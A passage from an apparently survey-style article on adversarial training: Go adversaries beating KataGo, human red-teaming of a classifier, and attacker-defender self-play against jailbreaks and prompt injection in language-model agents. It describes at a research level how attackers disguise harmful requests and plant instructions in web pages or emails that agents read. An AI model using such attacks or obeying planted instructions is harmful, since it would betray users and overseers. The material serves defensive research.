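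A random starting point doesn't always prevent the collapse. In a control experiment from *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, FGSM training with a random start and an extra penalty still collapsed in one of three runs. With a modified attack step, the same method reached 49.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

Pan's repair tests the classifier against PGD after every epoch and resets the weights to their running average if robustness has dropped too far. The underlying training method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without the resets, but in none of four runs with them. Accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.5% in those four runs. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset, the repaired method scored slightly higher than multi-step training with about half the computation.

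Training can therefore rely mostly on attacks that take little compute, as long as a stronger one checks the result regularly. One check per epoch is enough here because training can go back to robust weights. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, which had no such reset, using the exact verifier on every tenth step only slowed the worst collapse. Pan's final CIFAR-10 classifier avoids collapse but still gets about half the images wrong under attack.

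### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained an adversary that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games. Robustness should be easier to achieve in Go because the rules are exact, the attacker can make only legal moves, and the best programs play far better than any person. The adversary plays so badly that amateurs can beat it. It beats KataGo by luring it into building a ring of stones around a small group and then capturing the whole ring, a danger that KataGo fails to detect.

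In December 2022, KataGo's developer began to include such positions in its training, and the original adversary eventually stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new adversaries against KataGo's December 2023 network (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). One won 65% of its games with a slightly different ring. Another won 91% with an unrelated trick that made KataGo give away two stones, but only when KataGo searched relatively little. The developer added positions from both to the training, which cut their win rates to 3% and 0%. Another new adversary then won 75% of its games against the May 2024 network.

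Each of these defences responded to existing attacks. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of defence and attack to see whether the attacks would run out. In each round, the defender first trained by playing the latest adversary in 18% of its games and playing itself in the rest to preserve its general skill. A new adversary then trained against the improved defender.

The final defender lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. The researchers then tested it against the adversary from the last round, which it had not trained against, and two adversaries developed without access to the earlier defenders. In the table, a GPU-day is one day of computing on a V100 chip. Visits measure how much the defender searches before each move, and even 512 are enough for superhuman play.

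| Adversary | Total training cost | Wins against the final defender |
|---|---|---|
| From the ninth round | 7,337 GPU-days, of which 1,005 were in that round | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
| New, from an early version of the original adversary | 1,401 GPU-days | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| New, from the finished original adversary | 2,434 GPU-days, of which 211 were against the final defender | 91% at 512 visits, 5% at 4,096 |

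Training the final defender took 28,296 GPU-days, including KataGo's original training and the training of the adversaries from the first eight rounds. The new adversary that took the least compute to train used about 5% as much as the defender it beat. Within the nine rounds, though, the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days to train and the defenders 282, so patching a known weakness took much less compute than finding a new one.

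The defence also made the model weaker in ordinary play. With equal search, the original KataGo network won 66% of its games against the final defender.

### Why the Go defences kept failing

These results don't look like cycling, because each defender could usually beat all the earlier adversaries when it searched at least 16 positions per move. The training data still included games from every previous round, which probably helped. The adversaries also tended to beat all the earlier defenders.

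Training against the attacker helped the defender somewhat, mainly when it used a lot of search. The original adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train and won 97% of its games against the undefended network at 4,096 visits. A new adversary, which started from an early version of the original, won only 4% against the final defender at the same number of visits after 1,401 GPU-days of training. At 256 visits, however, the new adversary was winning more than 60% of its games after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended network.

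The defences kept failing because the same weakness could be exploited in many variations. Every adversary in the nine rounds used a ring, and so did both new ones, although one of them started from an early version that had not yet learned to. The rings differed in size, position and what was inside them. A person who can defend against one can defend against them all, but the defenders seem to have learned each variation almost separately. Changing the type of neural network didn't help either. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program based on a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network, and an adversary beat it in 78% of games.

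Nine rounds can't establish whether the supply of weaknesses is endless. Researchers could train several new adversaries against the defender from each round and record how much computing each needs to win half its games. A steady rise across rounds would indicate progress, while no rise would mean that the weaknesses aren't running out. This experiment would test the suggestion in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that much more adversarial training might eventually make exploiting KataGo require too much computing to be practical.

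The adversaries would need large training budgets. In rounds 5, 6 and 8, the adversaries made little progress, which made the defenders look robust, but the ninth adversary later beat all three. Training can also stall for a long time and then suddenly succeed. The original adversary barely improved for a few hundred GPU-days before it found a strategy that worked against a defender with a lot of search.

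Tests against known adversaries can't show whether a learner-verifier loop converges. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), for example, tests a network with convolutional and transformer layers against the existing ring adversary. Tseng and colleagues' final defender would also do well on that test.

### People as attackers

Language tasks often have no exact rule for what counts as a failure, so early experiments used human attackers. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to check sentences that a language model proposed for stories and reject any that introduced an injury to a character.

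The researchers attacked the classifier in three rounds. Contractors first wrote examples that the classifier wrongly accepted. GPT-3 then paraphrased those examples, and in the last round the contractors used a tool that highlighted important words and suggested replacements. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the examples collected so far.

To test the result, contractors made new attacks on all four classifiers without knowing which one they were attacking. With the tool, they needed 13 minutes on average to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without the tool, they needed 20 and 44 minutes. This is progress, but attackers with the tool needed only 13 more minutes to fool the final classifier.

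Ordinary test data would not have revealed the improvement. Each classifier, including the one with no adversarial training, missed two or three of the 2,447 sentences that described injuries in ordinary model output. Adversarial training didn't make the system less useful, although all four classifiers used a very strict threshold that rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences.

Most examples that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones, so most of its weaknesses were old ones that nobody had found yet, not new ones that training had created. The contractors' attacks were also narrow. The contractors mostly found borderline cases against the stronger classifiers, while the researchers found more blatant failures by using the same tool with different strategies.

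### Training attacker and defender together

More recent work replaces the contractors with a language model that learns to attack while the defender learns to resist. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use one model for both roles. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the defender responds to it. A separate model then judges whether the response is harmful and whether it is a refusal. The defender loses points for harmful responses and for refusing harmless requests.

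They also prove that at a Nash equilibrium of a simplified version of this game, the defender responds safely to every prompt. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores zero and a harmful response scores below zero. The defender can guarantee zero by always refusing, so it scores at least zero at equilibrium. If some prompt produced a harmful response, the attacker would switch to that prompt and push the score below zero. As in the debate theorems, the judge's verdict defines what counts as safe, and the proof doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium.

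The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B. Some versions also trained on the original model's own responses to ordinary requests, to preserve its general usefulness.

| Training | Harmful responses to disguised requests | Win rate against GPT-4o on ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 36.9% |
| Defender only, fixed attacks | 51.4% | 22.5% |
| Attacker and defender together | 27.2% | 21.0% |
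| Defender only, with ordinary responses | 50.5% | 35.5% |
| Both together, with ordinary responses | 37.2% | 38.1% |

Training against an attacker that adapts clearly helps more than training against a fixed set of attacks. But when the training left out ordinary responses, the model lost more than 40% of its win rate on ordinary instructions. Adding them restored the model's usefulness but lost some of the safety gain.

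The researchers also tested the final model with three automated attack methods that they hadn't used in training. Two use a single message, and their success rates fell from 21.8% to 10.8% and from 17.0% to 10.5%. The third uses a longer conversation, and its success rate fell only from 76% to 66%. The training game lasted a single exchange, so the attacker in training was probably too narrow to prepare the model for long conversations.

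In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) train separate attacker and defender models because, they argue, a model that can write harmful attacks is unsafe as a defender. *MAGIC* (2026) also uses two models. Under a zero-sum reward, an attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, so Paulus and colleagues instead reward the attacker when the defender answers a harmful request or fails to help with a harmless one. They report that their defender became more helpful and harder to attack.

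Their analysis also explains why these games need not cycle in principle. If the defender could choose its response to each prompt separately, its best response to a prompt wouldn't depend on how often the attacker used that prompt. One defender could then do well against every attacker, just as a correct program in CEGIS passes every test. A real model uses the same weights for all prompts, so training it to resist a new attack can weaken its resistance to an old one.

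### Past opponents and demonstrations

One remedy for forgetting is to keep old opponents in training. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads during a task, such as a web page or email. The attacker can try several times within one task and adapt to what the agent does. The agent earns a positive reward only if it both completes the task and resists the attack, so it gains nothing by refusing to work.

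Zhang and colleagues trained the attacker and defender against current and earlier versions of each other. They then ran the trained attackers against two stronger models and trained the defender to imitate those models' behavior in the cases where they completed the task safely. All the defenders in the table started as Qwen3.5-9B and faced the same adaptive attacker.

| Defender | Tasks completed without attack | Successful attacks | Tasks completed safely under attack |
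|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.9% | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Trained alone on fixed attacks | 75.6% | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Trained with a current attacker | 80.0% | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Trained with current and past attackers | 79.2% | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| The same, then trained on demonstrations | 80.5% | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Training against past opponents helped a little, but each setup was trained only once, so the difference may be partly due to chance. With joint training alone, about a quarter of attacks still succeeded against the defender. Most of the improvement came from the demonstrations.

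The joint training also improved the results of training on demonstrations. In a separate comparison, the original model had a 15.0% attack success rate after training on demonstrations collected under fixed attacks. Using the trained attackers to collect the demonstrations reduced this to 6.0%, and also replacing the original model with the jointly trained defender reduced it to about 0.25%. The same two models supplied the demonstrations in all three cases, and the amount of training was equal.

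Training the attacker first and the defender afterwards is simpler. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) generates attacks against a frozen model, then trains the defender. These attacks can become outdated as the defender changes. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) trains an attacker against several defenders that keep learning. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the attacker earns rewards for successful attacks, and the defenders earn rewards for resisting them and finishing their tasks. Zhang and colleagues point out that such joint training can still leave exploitable weaknesses.

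### Testing with a fresh attacker

The most informative test of a defender, as with the verifiers in prover-verifier games, is to train a new attacker against the frozen final model. Zhang and colleagues came close to this when they froze their final defender and trained an attacker further against it. The attacker's success rate peaked at 0.59%. However, the attacker continued from an earlier stage of the same joint training, and it had started from the same base model as the defender.

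A less familiar attacker succeeded much more often. On AgentLAB, a separate set of tasks with attacks written by GPT-5.4, 14.1% of attacks succeeded against the final defender, down from 37.4% before any training and 15.8% before the demonstrations. The demonstrations made little difference to these attacks, though they had almost eliminated successful attacks by the familiar attacker. Some of the gap between the two attackers may come from the different tasks, but the 0.2% figure clearly doesn't apply to attackers in general.

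A new attacker's training settings also have to suit the defence. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) trained six defences for reinforcement learning agents and tested them against 432 learned attackers, each with different training settings. The settings that produced the strongest attackers against one defence mostly differed from the best settings against another. A developer who tunes an attacker on an undefended model and reuses its settings to test a defence may therefore overestimate how well the defence works.

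*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) uses a better design. It trains a separate attacker against each defended and undefended model, then tests that attacker on examples from its training and on 108 new ones, with eight attempts at each. If all 864 attempts on the new examples failed and were independent, the 95% upper bound on the attacker's success rate would be about 0.35%. Attempts on the same example aren't independent, so the true bound would be higher.

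The number of attempts also matters, so a robustness score means little without the attacker's budget. When Zhang and colleagues used four attackers from the joint training and allowed eight attempts per case, the share of cases with at least one successful attack rose from 0.25% to 4.97%. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found a larger effect with much stronger models. The most robust model tested, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% at the largest budget.
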